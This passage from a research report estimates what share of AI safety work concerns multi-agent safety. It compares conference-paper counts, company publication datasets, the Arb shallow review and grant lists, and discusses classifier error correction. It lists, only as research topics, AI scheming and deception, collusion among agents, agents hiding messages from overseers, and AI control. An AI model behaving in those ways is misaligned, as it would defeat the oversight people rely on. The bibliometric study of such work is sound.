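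Safety and ethics papers also differ in subject. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,780 safety papers with 1,775 ethics papers and classified 95.4 percent of them as not engaging with the tensions between the fields. Collusion among AI agents came up mostly in the safety papers, and concern about pluralistic values mostly in the ethics papers. Some of this division arises because they counted everything from two ethics conferences as ethics. They also found that both fields study how AI systems can learn human preferences.

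The choice of denominator affects whether multi-principal work is counted. A paper on how one model should weigh the wishes of several communities may well appear at a fairness conference. A safety-only count then leaves it out of both the numerator and the denominator, even if the coder's rule is wide enough to accept it. The resulting share therefore does not measure how much of this work exists.

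Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, provide figures for working out how much this could matter. They mainly wanted to know how often safety research deals with racial harm, and they used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found 2,182 safety papers, 19 of them on multi-agent safety, and 4,226 ethics papers. Let *m* be the multi-agent papers among *N* safety papers, and *k* the multi-principal papers among *E* ethics papers. Adding the ethics papers changes the share from

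*m* / *N*  to  (*m* + *k*) / (*N* + *E*).

The share rises only if *k* / *E* is greater than *m* / *N*, which is 19 / 2,182, or 0.87 percent. At least 37 of the 4,226 ethics papers would therefore have to be multi-principal. With 100 such papers, the share would be 1.9 percent, about twice the safety-only figure. Silva and Oduro have no ethics category for multi-principal work, so *k* is unknown. It could easily exceed 37, since they put 313 papers under normative and philosophical foundations and 94 under participatory design, and some papers in either group might qualify.

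The boundary between safety and the rest of machine learning is just as uncertain. Silva and Oduro found 1,882 of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers in their own collection, but classified only 27 percent of them as safety. They put 31 percent under reliability and explanation, 32 percent under general machine learning and the rest under ethics. The classifications differ mainly because Roytburg and Miller count robustness in general as safety, while Silva and Oduro count only work on risks from highly capable systems, such as misuse and loss of control. If ten of the 1,882 papers were about multi-agent safety and all ten counted as safety under both definitions, their share would be 0.5 percent under the broad definition and 1.9 percent under the narrow one.

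This disagreement is not visible in the totals, which are similar. Roytburg and Miller's 2,874 safety papers and Silva and Oduro's 2,182 are largely different papers. The years covered also differ, because Roytburg and Miller did not have the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine learning conferences.

### One numerator, three denominators

The table divides Silva and Oduro's 19 multi-agent papers by three of these bodies of research.

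| Denominator | Papers | 19 papers as a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Silva and Oduro, safety only | 2,182 | 0.87 |
| Roytburg and Miller, safety and ethics | 6,442 | 0.29 |
| ETO, broad definition of safety | about 45,000 | 0.04 |

The highest percentage is about 20 times the lowest. By comparison, changing the inclusion rule for the eight difficult works in the previous section changed the numerator by a factor of three.

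Only the first row is a true share, because all 19 papers are among the 2,182. The other rows divide the same 19 papers by different totals to isolate the effect of the denominator, but they combine collections that cover different years and publications. ETO's collection extends well beyond ten conferences, so a proper search of it would almost certainly find more than 19 multi-agent papers. The second row is less misleading, because dividing by Silva and Oduro's 6,408 safety and ethics papers gives nearly the same result, 0.30 percent, if none of the ethics papers qualify.

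The count of 19 is probably too low. Like the 2026 count of conference papers mentioned earlier, Silva and Oduro's totals assign each safety paper to one main subdomain, which tends to hide multi-agent work. Their models used only titles and abstracts, and the collection leaves out workshops, journals and preprints. Some other prominent safety topics have even fewer papers in the collection, with 14 on scheming and deception and two on control, meaning methods for limiting the damage an uncooperative AI system could do.

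The denominator also changes from year to year. Silva and Oduro found 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025. If the conferences had accepted two multi-agent safety papers in each of those years, the share would have fallen from 5.9 percent to 0.16 percent with no change in the amount of multi-agent work. A single share for the whole period mostly reflects its last two years, which contributed 85 percent of the safety papers.

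## Counting conference papers with a language model

The 2026 count of conference papers mentioned earlier has a separate category for multi-agent safety. It covers every paper accepted from 2019 to 2026 at three of the largest machine learning conferences: the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). The exception is NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place. The count classifies 2,328 of the 55,794 papers as AI safety, and 45 of those, or 1.9 percent, as multi-agent safety.

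### How the project sorted the papers

A language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek sorted the papers into four classes based on their titles and abstracts. The safety class covers misalignment and risks from the most advanced AI systems. Another class covers truthfulness, reliability and explainability, and a third covers ethics and fairness. The fourth, "general capabilities", covers everything else, including most of machine learning.

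The model then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subdomains and scored how central safety was to the paper on a seven-point scale. A stricter count could include only the papers above a chosen score. The researchers revised their instructions to the model several times and published the final version with the model's explanations for each decision.

To find out who had produced or supported the safety papers, the researchers searched the full texts for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model classified each match as an author's employer, an acknowledgement or a passing mention. Of roughly 2,300 papers with an available text, about 600 had a confirmed link to an organisation or funder on the list. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, appeared in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, and the next most common philanthropic funder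 appeared in 10.

The share of safety papers with such a link fell from 5 of 9 in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026. Most of the growth therefore came from researchers with no visible connection to the established safety organisations. A count based on those organisations' staff or grants would miss most of these papers, whatever their subject.

### Forty-five papers in eight years

| Subdomain | Papers | Percentage of safety papers |
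|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28.2 |
| Alignment training | 457 | 19.6 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 12.8 |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 12.3 |
| Safeguards | 199 | 8.5 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7.0 |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | 55 | 2.4 |
| Monitoring | 53 | 2.3 |
| **Multi-agent safety** | **45** | **1.9** |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1.5 |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 1.2 |
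| Policy and governance | 26 | 1.1 |
| Control | 9 | 0.4 |
| Strategy and forecasting | 8 | 0.3 |
| Model organisms | 5 | 0.2 |
| Biorisk | 3 | 0.1 |
| AI welfare | 2 | 0.1 |

Multi-agent safety ranks ninth of the 17 subdomains, ahead of scheming and control, two topics that get a lot of attention in discussions of advanced AI. But its share is small, because the six largest subdomains hold 89 percent of the papers. For every paper on multi-agent safety, there are about ten on alignment training and 15 on interpretability. The ranking depends on how the researchers divided the field. For example, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) overlaps with adversarial robustness, and combining the two would move multi-agent safety up to eighth.

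The table below gives the yearly totals. The last column shows how many multi-agent papers each year would have had if the share had always been 1.9 percent.

| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Safety as a percentage of accepted papers | Multi-agent papers at a constant 1.9 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 2020 | 3,669 | 26 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 2021 | 4,674 | 31 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
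| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2 | 7.2 |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1 | 14.4 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3 | 19.3 |

The number of safety papers rose from 26 in 2020 to 999 in 2026, which is an incomplete year, so a constant multi-agent share would mean about 38 times as many multi-agent papers. The early years have too few papers to show a trend. The count for 2020 to 2022 is 105 safety papers. If 1.9 percent of safety research had been multi-agent, the chance of finding no multi-agent paper among those 105 would still have been about one in eight.

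The count by Silva and Oduro hints at when the 45 papers appeared. Their ten conferences include these three, and for 2020 to 2025 the two projects collected almost the same number of papers from them (40,885 and 41,114). Silva and Oduro found 19 multi-agent safety papers at all ten conferences in those years. If the two projects had applied the category in the same way, at least 26 of the 45 papers would have to come from 2019 or 2026. Since 2019 had only nine safety papers, nearly all of the 26 would be from 2026 and would make up about 2.6 percent of that year's safety papers. The share at the three conferences for 2020 to 2025 would be at most 1.4 percent.

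That would mean the share is rising, but the projects may have applied their categories differently. The three-conference count also has more papers on scheming (34, compared with 14) and on dangerous capability evaluations (55, compared with 11). These are young topics that may also have grown quickly in 2026, so only a breakdown of the 45 papers by year could distinguish between the two explanations.

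### Cooperative agents filed under general capabilities

The count can miss a multi-agent paper at the first step, when the model chooses among the four classes. Melting Pot, the set of tests for cooperation described earlier, appeared at ICML in 2021. Because its abstract doesn't mention safety, the model probably classed it as general capabilities. It would class much other research on cooperative MARL the same way. The multi-agent safety subdomain leaves these papers out, because the model assigns subdomains only to papers it has already classed as safety.

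If *x* such papers belong in the count, then

share = (45 + *x*) / (2,328 + *x*).

| Papers added | Multi-agent share (percent) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 2.8 |
| 50 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 6.0 |
| 200 | 9.7 |

Adding 200 papers would multiply the share by five, although 200 is less than 0.4 percent of the papers that the model left out of the safety class. Those papers probably include at least 200 on cooperative MARL. In *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, Singh and Pretorius (2022) analysed 75 papers accepted between 2016 and 2022. Their sample wasn't limited to these three conferences, but the conferences accepted about two and a half times as many papers from 2023 to 2026 as in the previous four years.

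It is much less clear that 200 of these papers are relevant to safety. Singh and Pretorius studied how researchers measure progress in cooperative MARL and found evaluation practices that cast doubt on the reported gains. A better algorithm for coordinating a team of simulated robots may do nothing to prevent conflict or collusion. If only one in ten of the 200 papers qualified, the share would be 2.8 percent.

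The figure of 9.7 percent also depends on a lenient rule for cooperative MARL and a strict rule for every other topic. Research on reliability, for example, may help with safety without mentioning it. Suppose the same leniency brought in 2,000 papers on other topics as well as the 200 on cooperative MARL. The multi-agent share would then be 245 out of 4,528, or 5.4 percent. This is still almost three times the published figure, so how the model classifies cooperative MARL could affect the result more than any other decision in the project.

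The count can also miss multi-principal papers at the same step if the model classifies them as ethics and fairness. The 1.9 percent is therefore closest to a narrow count, which includes only papers that involve several AI systems and show a safety purpose in the abstract.

### Papers with two subjects

The second step misses some multi-agent papers because each paper gets only one label. A study of collusion between AI debaters might go under scalable oversight, which is research on supervising systems that people can't easily check. A paper on an attack that spreads from agent to agent could go under red-teaming, and a study of agents that hide messages from their overseers could go under scheming or monitoring.

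These papers are already in the total of 2,328, so counting them as multi-agent would raise the numerator without changing the denominator. If one in ten of the 450 papers on scalable oversight and red-teaming also concerned interacting systems, the number of multi-agent papers would double from 45 to 90, and the share would be 3.9 percent. One in ten is only an illustration, but a coder could measure the actual fraction by rereading the 450 papers.

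Silva and Oduro's model could assign each paper an optional secondary subdomain, but their published totals count only the primary one. Adding the papers with multi-agent safety as a secondary label to the 19 that have it as their primary label would show how many papers the published total leaves out.

### Correcting for classification errors

Even with clear categories, a language model will misclassify some papers. Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and they can correct the estimate if they know the test's sensitivity and specificity. Here, sensitivity is the proportion of multi-agent safety papers that the model labels as such, and specificity is the proportion of other safety papers that it correctly excludes.

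The observed share is made up of correctly labelled papers and false positives:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share).

Solving this for the true share gives

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that the estimator fails when its denominator is zero, because the test is then as likely to flag a non-case as a true case and its results contain no information. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends the same correction when a language model grades other models' answers.

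The researchers' summary of the three-conference count gives no error rates, so the rates below are assumptions. The table applies the formula to the observed 45 out of 2,328 papers.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True share (percent) | True papers | Found | Missed | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.99 | 1.4 | 31 | 22 | 9 | 23 |
| 0.60 | 0.995 | 2.4 | 56 | 34 | 22 | 11 |
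| 0.60 | 0.999 | 3.1 | 71 | 43 | 28 | 2 |

For the first row, the calculation is

(0.0193 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0093 / 0.69 ≈ 0.014.

At a specificity of 0.99, about half of the 45 multi-agent labels would be wrong. Nearly all safety papers are about something other than multi-agent problems, so even a 1 percent error rate among them produces about 23 false positives. At a specificity of 0.98 there would be about 47, enough to explain the whole count even if none of the papers were about multi-agent problems. The formula then gives a slightly negative share, which in practice means zero.

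Sensitivity has less effect on the raw total because there are few real cases to miss. Lee and colleagues show that errors make the observed share too high when the true share is below

(1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity)

and too low when it is above that level. With the rates in the first row, the threshold is 3.2 percent, so the raw count overstates a true share of 1.4 percent. In the second row it is 1.2 percent, and the raw count understates a true share of 2.4 percent.

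These calculations take the 2,328 safety papers as given, but the first step must have produced errors too. The model classed only 9 of the 2,701 papers from 2019 as safety, so it wrongly accepted at most 0.33 percent of that year's papers. If the rate was no higher in other years, at most about 190 of the 2,328 safety papers are false positives. The rate may have risen, however, since later papers on language models use words like "safety" and "alignment" whether or not safety is their subject. The 2019 figure can't be used to estimate how many safety papers the model missed.

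### How to audit the count

The easiest check is to read the 45 papers. This would take one person a few days and would show how many are false positives without assuming a specificity. Precision is the proportion of positive labels that are correct. When ETO built the classifier for its much broader count of safety research, it labeled training examples with simple rules and kept only rules with a precision of at least 74 percent. If the 45 labels had a precision of 74 percent, about 33 would be correct.

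Missed papers are harder to find because they could be anywhere among the other 55,749. One approach is to search the papers outside the safety class for terms such as "collusion", "social dilemma" and "multi-agent". Searching for "agent" alone would return too many papers, since reinforcement learning researchers use the word for any system that learns by acting. ICML's records also have a subject area for multi-agent reinforcement learning, which would help find papers that use none of these terms.

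Roytburg and Miller applied keywords before the language model rather than after it. Their 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms removed many irrelevant papers without running the model on them, but would also have removed relevant papers with unusual vocabulary. In an audit, keywords work better as a second check on papers that the model has rejected.

For example, suppose a search returns 1,500 rejected papers, and a coder reads a random 300 of them and decides that 20 (6.7 percent) are about multi-agent safety. That suggests about 100 missed papers among the 1,500, which would raise the share from 1.9 to 6.0 percent. Allowing for sampling error, the number missed could be anywhere from about 65 to 150, and the share from 4.6 to 7.9 percent.

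The count would still miss papers that contain none of the keywords, and a small random sample won't reveal them. If a coder read 300 of the remaining 52,000 or so papers and found none on multi-agent safety, as many as 1 percent of them could still qualify. That would be about 520 papers, more than ten times the published count. Reading 3,000 and finding none would lower the limit to about 52 papers.

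To estimate the model's sensitivity, a researcher needs a set of papers that people have confirmed are about multi-agent safety. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) estimates sensitivity as the share of confirmed positives that the model also labels positive. Specificity is the share of confirmed negatives that the model also labels negative. Positives are so rare that the researcher has to add likely cases to the sample.

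Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the hand-labelled set is enriched, so that its proportion of positives differs from the full collection's, provided that the model's error rates are the same in both. That condition may well fail here. Papers found by searching for "multi-agent" are easier to recognise than papers that never use the term, so testing the model on them will make its sensitivity look too high. A better set would include papers from other sources, such as reading lists compiled by hand, and some from each year.

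The number of labeled negatives matters as well. Suppose an auditor labels 50 positives and 500 negatives and obtains the error rates in the first row of the last table. The corrected share is 1.4 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval that Lee and colleagues propose would run from zero to nearly 3 percent. Most of the uncertainty comes from specificity, which is estimated from only five errors among the 500 negatives. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), intervals can also widen sharply when sensitivity and specificity sum to only slightly more than 1. Reading all 2,328 safety papers may be simpler than labeling enough for a precise correction.

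Silva and Oduro did several of these checks on their own count. They instructed their screening model to keep borderline papers, because a second, more detailed reading could remove them later. That reading confirmed 2,182 of 3,172 possible safety papers. They also ran samples through another language model, whose decisions to keep or drop a paper matched the first model's 98 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.89.

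One of the researchers then labelled the cases where the two models disagreed. She sided with the first model on 12 of the 30 disputed screening decisions. The other 18 were all papers that the first model had kept and she would have dropped, including game theory papers that used fairness only as a motivating example.

That result is less reassuring for multi-agent work than it looks. Both models had the same instructions, so they would probably both put a paper like Melting Pot outside safety, and it would never appear among the disagreements. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that their check can't find errors the models share. They also report agreement on groups of subdomains (85 percent, with a kappa of 0.83), and their scheme groups multi-agent safety with scalable oversight, so the models would have counted as agreeing even if one had labeled a paper multi-agent safety and the other scalable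 oversight.

Publishing the instructions lets others look for this kind of problem and rerun the classification with a different rule. The three-conference project has released its prompts, code and data, including the model's reasoning for each paper. With these, someone could add an instruction to accept research on cooperation between AI agents and see how far the figure of 45 rises. Silva and Oduro summarise their prompts and say they will release the full versions when their paper is accepted.

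### Work outside the three conferences

The three-conference count leaves out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts. The paper calls this an important limitation, since much AI safety research appears only in those forms, and presents its figures as a measure of how far safety has become part of wider AI research, not as a study of the whole safety field. The count therefore misses two of the main works on multi-agent safety, Critch and Krueger's agenda and the report on multi-agent risks by Hammond and colleagues, because neither was a paper at one of these conferences.

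The omission may or may not lower the share, because forum posts and preprints also contain much research on interpretability, scheming and control. Including the missing material would raise the share only if more than 1.9 percent of it were multi-agent work. That is plausible for workshops devoted to cooperative AI but less certain for safety forums as a whole.

The researchers also caution that the boundaries between safety and the neighbouring classes are fuzzy, and that the model saw only titles and abstracts. They did not score how much each paper matters for existential risk, because they found that language models judge this poorly and people sometimes contradict one another. They estimate that their search for organisations missed about 10 percent of affiliations. The 2026 total will grow considerably once it includes NeurIPS, which supplied about 43 percent of the three conferences'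 papers in 2025.

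## Counting by hand: company papers and lists of research agendas

Much of the safety research that never reaches a conference comes from AI companies or appears as preprints and forum posts. Two projects collected such work and sorted it largely by hand. One found no multi-agent safety papers at three leading AI companies. The other, a 2025 review of research agendas, placed 8 percent of the work it listed in a multi-agent category. These are the lowest and highest shares from any existing count.

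### Eighty company papers

Delaney and colleagues studied what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They wanted to help governments and charities avoid paying for research that the companies were already doing. They included a paper if it was on a company's website or its first author listed the company as an affiliation. The paper also had to be relevant to "safe AI development", meaning the development of AI systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. This requirement excluded research on AI governance, fixing systems after release and making society more resilient to AI.

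They read the companies' websites and used a program to search paper titles on a preprint server for safety terms. They then put each of the 80 papers in one category, usually after reading only the title and abstract.

| Category | Papers |
|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
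| Honest AI | 3 |
| Safety by design | 2 |
| Unlearning | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 |
| **Multi-agent safety** | **0** |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 |

Eighty papers are too few to conclude much from a zero. If 1.9 percent of company safety papers had been about multi-agent safety, as in the three-conference count, a random set of 80 would still contain none about one time in five. A zero is also a poor predictor of the next few years. Control had no papers either, but the 2025 review of agendas lists 22 outputs on it and names all three companies among those doing the work.

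### What the search missed

The original Melting Pot paper came out in 2021, before the study period. Its successor, Melting Pot 2.0, came out during it, but its title contained none of the search terms. Delaney and colleagues say other relevant papers were missing because the first author worked elsewhere or because DeepMind's website didn't link to them. They write that the count of zero "underrepresents" the companies' work on multi-agent risks. They also note that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind were on the board of the Cooperative AI Foundation.

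As examples of the missing work, they cite four papers from 2022 and 2023, including Melting Pot 2.0 and a review of cooperation in multi-agent learning. Adding these would give 4 out of 84 papers, or 4.8 percent, but would correct the search for only one topic.

The dataset also missed papers on interpretability. Arthur Conmy, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, commented below *IAPS*, a forum post by Stein-Perlman (2024), that the dataset missed about half of the company's output on the subject. He named three missing papers, and two more that would qualify if the researchers defined interpretability as broadly as they had defined human feedback. Adding these five papers and the four on multi-agent topics would make the multi-agent share 4 out of 89, or 4.5 percent. A better search would probably find more papers on both topics.

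Delaney replied that the missing papers had no search term in their titles and no link on the company's website. He accepted that this was a limitation but declined to add them because that would treat the companies inconsistently. Because the researchers relied on company websites, they also counted a set of short interpretability updates that Anthropic described as a paper on its site, but not similar posts by Google DeepMind's team.

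An earlier version of the study left out some relevant papers because of errors in the code. The researchers published a corrected version in September 2024, and the figures above come from it.

### The forecast about company incentives

Companies may do research that they don't publish, so Delaney and colleagues also considered how each kind of work might benefit a company's reputation, its position under regulation and the usefulness of its products. When harm comes from an interaction between several companies' AI systems, it is harder to tell which developer to blame than when a single system causes it, and harder to write effective rules. Rival companies might also have to test their systems together, which could raise antitrust concerns. But customers will want agents that deal well with other agents.

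In their summary, the researchers named multi-agent safety as one of three areas that had few or no papers and where they did not expect companies' incentives to increase much. They thought it might progress slowly without help from governments, charities or universities. In their full discussion, they were more cautious, writing that the topic would become more relevant as companies built more autonomous systems, but that some of the obstacles might remain.

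Google DeepMind has since done more multi-agent work than the summary suggests. Its researchers published *Distributional AGI Safety* in 2025, which has the same lead author as *Virtual Agent Economies*. The company also helped fund the June 2026 call for multi-agent research, which drew partly on *Distributional AGI Safety*, according to *Schmidt Sciences* (2026), a notice from the Technion. When it announced the call, Google DeepMind wrote that it had spent the past decade making individual models more capable, helpful and safe. That fits the 2024 result and suggests that the company's priorities have changed.

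Anthropic has also published experiments on teams of agents. There is less evidence of multi-agent work at OpenAI. The 2025 review lists it as a funder of one agenda in the multi-agent group, but that agenda is about fitting AI into human practices and institutions, which may involve only one AI system.

The forecast was therefore too pessimistic about at least one company, though not clearly wrong overall. The 2026 call funds outside researchers, and a company can do that while still having little reason to do much research of its own. Google DeepMind's partners in the call also include a charity and a government agency, the kinds of funder that Delaney and colleagues thought the field would need.

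Repeating the 2024 search for later years would be a better test, but it would miss the same kinds of papers. It would probably find *Distributional AGI Safety*, which has "safety" in the title, but it could easily miss *Virtual Agent Economies* unless the company's website linked to it.

### A category that mixes one agent with many

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined a larger collection of 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, covering January 2020 to March 2025. They used keywords and language models to identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities, and sorted them into eight categories.

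One category, "Multi-Agent and Agentic Safety", covers both the autonomy of single agents and interactions among several. A paper about one agent that deletes its user's files would get the same label as a paper about agents that collude, so counting the papers in this category would not give the multi-agent share.

The researchers describe agentic safety as "notably absent" from the companies' research. If the combined category is that small, its multi-agent part must be small too. But the language model gave each paper only one label, so agentic safety papers that also fitted alignment or testing may have been counted there instead. The published chart of papers by institution also omits figures below ten, so a missing number doesn't necessarily mean zero.

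Except for research taken from the Anthropic and OpenAI websites, Strauss and colleagues collected only papers whose title or abstract contained a term such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer". This would exclude much of the research on cooperation among agents trained by MARL. They also took some of their Anthropic and OpenAI papers from the dataset that Delaney and colleagues had built, so their study does not independently confirm the earlier finding of zero.

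### Sixty-two of 772 outputs

The highest figure comes from *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) by Arb Research, a research consultancy. The review groups papers and posts from the year to 30 November 2025 by research agenda, meaning a body of work with similar methods, aims or people. The compilers call it shallow because they spent only about two hours on each entry and are not specialists in most of the topics. They left out misuse, policy and indirect risks.

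The table adds up the outputs in each group of agendas.

| Group | Outputs | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box safety (controlling models without looking inside them) | 222 | 28.8 |
| White-box safety (interpretability) | 202 | 26.2 |
| Evaluations | 183 | 23.7 |
| Theory | 65 | 8.4 |
| **Multi-agent first** | **62** | **8.0** |
| Make AI solve it | 25 | 3.2 |
| Safety by construction | 13 | 1.7 |
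| **Total** | **772** | **100** |

The total excludes about 53 outputs listed in separate entries for AI companies, because some of them also appear under the agendas. Including them would lower the multi-agent share to 7.5 percent.

### What the multi-agent group contains

The review's website describes six agendas under the heading *Multi-agent first*. Only two of them are mainly about interactions among AI systems. The last column below sorts the agendas by the website's descriptions, using the distinction between multi-agent and multi-principal work. The staff figures are Arb Research's estimates.

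| Agenda | Outputs | Staff (FTE) | Closest type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory for aligning multiple AIs | 12 | 10 | Multi-agent |
| Tools for aligning multiple AIs | 12 | 10–15 | Multi-agent |
| Aligned to who? | 9 | 5–15 | Multi-principal |
| Aligning to the social contract | 8 | 5–10 | Multi-principal |
| Aligning to context | 8 | 5 | Other |
| Aligning what? | 13 | 5–10 | Other |
| **Total** | **62** | **40–65** | |

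"Aligned to who?" is about pluralistic alignment. Researchers working on the social contract want to derive an AI's values from the rules that citizens would agree on through ideal deliberation. Both topics involve several people, but neither requires more than one AI system.

"Aligning to context" is about fitting an AI to a role, such as adviser or collaborator, within existing human practices. "Aligning what?" covers institutions, markets and cultures, as well as the separate drives within one system. Some of this work is close to multi-agent safety, but the agendas are broader.

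The split gives

- multi-agent: 12 + 12 = 24, or 3.1 percent of the 772 outputs
- multi-principal: 9 + 8 = 17, or 2.2 percent
- other: 8 + 13 = 21, or 2.7 percent.

The 8 percent therefore depends on a very wide definition. The 3.1 percent is a better match for the 1.9 percent found in conference papers, although the two projects covered different publications and years.

Sorting whole agendas is crude, and some individual works don't fit. The tools agenda includes a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems, in which someone makes a choice that another party may already have predicted. These questions can test a single model's reasoning. Conversely, "Aligning what?" includes a post called *Multipolar AI is Underrated*. Relevant work also appears outside the group. Under red-teaming, the review lists a benchmark for collaboration and deception among language models, and under capability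 evaluations, it lists a study of AI agents in social dilemmas.

Removing four doubtful works from the 24 would lower the share to 2.6 percent, and adding three from elsewhere would raise it to 3.5 percent. Repeated entries affect the share less. Three works appear twice within the group, so the 62 entries represent 59 different works. One of them, *Distributional AGI Safety*, is listed under both "Tools for aligning multiple AIs" and "Aligning what?".

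### How many people work on it

The staff estimates for the six agendas total 40 to 65 FTE. The two agendas on aligning multiple AIs, theory and tools, account for 20 to 25 of these. Both list Caspar Oesterheld, Vincent Conitzer and Lewis Hammond as researchers, and Conitzer is also named under "Aligned to who?". If the compilers counted such people in full under each agenda, the true totals are lower. If the theory and tools agendas had exactly the same staff, their combined figure would be 10 to 15 FTE.

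The review gives no overall staff total, but the estimates for all agendas that have one add up to roughly 1,140 to 2,870 FTE, if "100+" is read as 100. The multi-agent group's share is then

40 / 1,140 ≈ 3.5 percent at the low end of the estimates, and
65 / 2,870 ≈ 2.3 percent at the high end.

These figures leave out what Arb Research calls iterative alignment, or improving a model by training it on judgements of its output. The compilers estimate that more than 500 people work on this "in some sense", mostly in company teams that also make the models more useful. Including 500 more people lowers the two shares to 2.4 and 1.9 percent. With or without them, the group's share of the people is much smaller than its share of the listed outputs.

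The range would be wider if the estimates were too high for some agendas and too low for others. Using the lowest figures for other agendas and the highest for the multi-agent group gives a share of 5.6 percent, not counting iterative alignment. Some agendas, including debate, have no estimate, and researchers with several interests may be counted more than once outside the multi-agent group too. The staff shares are therefore rough, but the highest is below 8 percent.

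### Why the list is not a sample

The gap between people and outputs probably has a lot to do with how the compilers made the list. They name six outputs for safeguards, an agenda with more than 100 FTE, and 13 for "Aligning what?", which has 5 to 10 FTE. They head each list "Some outputs" and don't try to match the number of outputs to the size of the agenda.

In a simple random sample, every paper has the same chance of selection, so the sample's multi-agent share is a fair estimate of the field's. In a curated list, the chance depends on what the compilers find and consider worth including. Let *L* be the multi-agent share of the list, and let *k* be how many times as likely a multi-agent output is to be listed as any other safety output. Then

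true share = *L* / (*L* + *k*(1 − *L*)).

| *k* | True share if the list shows 8.0 percent |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14.9 percent |
| 1 | 8.0 percent |
| 3 | 2.8 percent |

Nobody has measured *k*. The staff figures suggest it is above 1, since the list gives small agendas relatively more space. The search methods could lower it. Arb Research's program searched for preprints with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, and for papers by about 120 safety researchers. An economist's paper on collusion among pricing agents might meet neither condition. The compilers added many items by hand, which could reduce this gap or create new ones.

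A longer list chosen in the same way wouldn't solve the problem. A confidence interval around the 8 percent would also be misleading, because it would account for chance but not for the compilers' choices. Someone could estimate *k* by drawing random papers from a broader collection, deciding which are about multi-agent safety, and checking how many of each kind are in the review.

The review also contains errors. A reader from AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, reported that all three titles listed for its work were invented, although the links led to real work. One listed critique apparently didn't exist, and its link looked like a placeholder made by a language model. The reader didn't know whether other sections had the same problem.

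Arb Research used language models to collect, filter and sort links, and the compilers say they watched the results closely and then went through the filtered links by hand. The three false titles don't affect the count, because each stood for a real output, but anyone who classifies the 772 outputs should open the links rather than rely on the titles.

### Three editions of the review

The 2025 review was the third in an annual series, and the treatment of multi-agent work changed in each edition.

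| Edition | Links, approximately | Where multi-agent work appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 200 | "Cooperation" under theory, and one entry on language-model interactions under evaluations |
| 2024 | 300 | "Understand cooperation" under theory |
| 2025 | 800 | A separate group with six agendas |

The 2023 edition included any agenda that its compilers had heard of and that at least one person had recently worked on. Gavin, one of the compilers, warned that the post probably contained more than ten inaccurate claims. The entry on language-model interactions described one research group, with about four full-time-equivalent staff and $300,000. The group aimed to study how large systems of models behave together, in contrast to what the entry called the field's "singleton focus".

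The cooperation heading in the 2024 edition had four entries, covering pluralistic alignment and collective intelligence, the work of two organisations, and alternatives to describing values with utility functions. The 2025 multi-agent group includes similar topics, so it is partly a reorganisation of older material. For example, it lists *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* under both "Aligning to context" and "Aligning to the social contract".

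The table is weak evidence of rapid growth. Its figures of 4 FTE for 2023 and 20 to 25 FTE for 2025 are not directly comparable, because the first covers one group of researchers and the second covers two whole agendas. The number of links rose by about 170 percent between 2024 and 2025, although Arb Research estimates that the field grows by only about 20 percent a year. The compilers say they "looked harder" in 2025, and they also doubled the time spent on each entry from one hour to two.

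The three editions therefore don't show whether the multi-agent share has risen or fallen. To find out, someone would have to apply the 2025 definitions to work from all three years and search equally hard for each year.

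## Adding up grants from funders devoted to multi-agent work

A few funders give money specifically for research on interacting AI systems. Adding up their grants gives a minimum for the numerator of the funding share, without having to separate multi-agent grants from other AI safety grants. Grants from general safety funders on the same topics would add to that total.

### Seventeen published grants

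The Cooperative AI Foundation's list of grants, last updated in December 2024, has 12 entries worth $2,722,119, £176,370 and €172,000. The two largest are for $500,000 each. One helped set up the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) at Carnegie Mellon University, and the other pays for research at Stanford on how people judge whether one agent is helping or hindering another. The smallest, £10,000, supported work on opponent shaping, in which an agent acts to influence what other agents learn.

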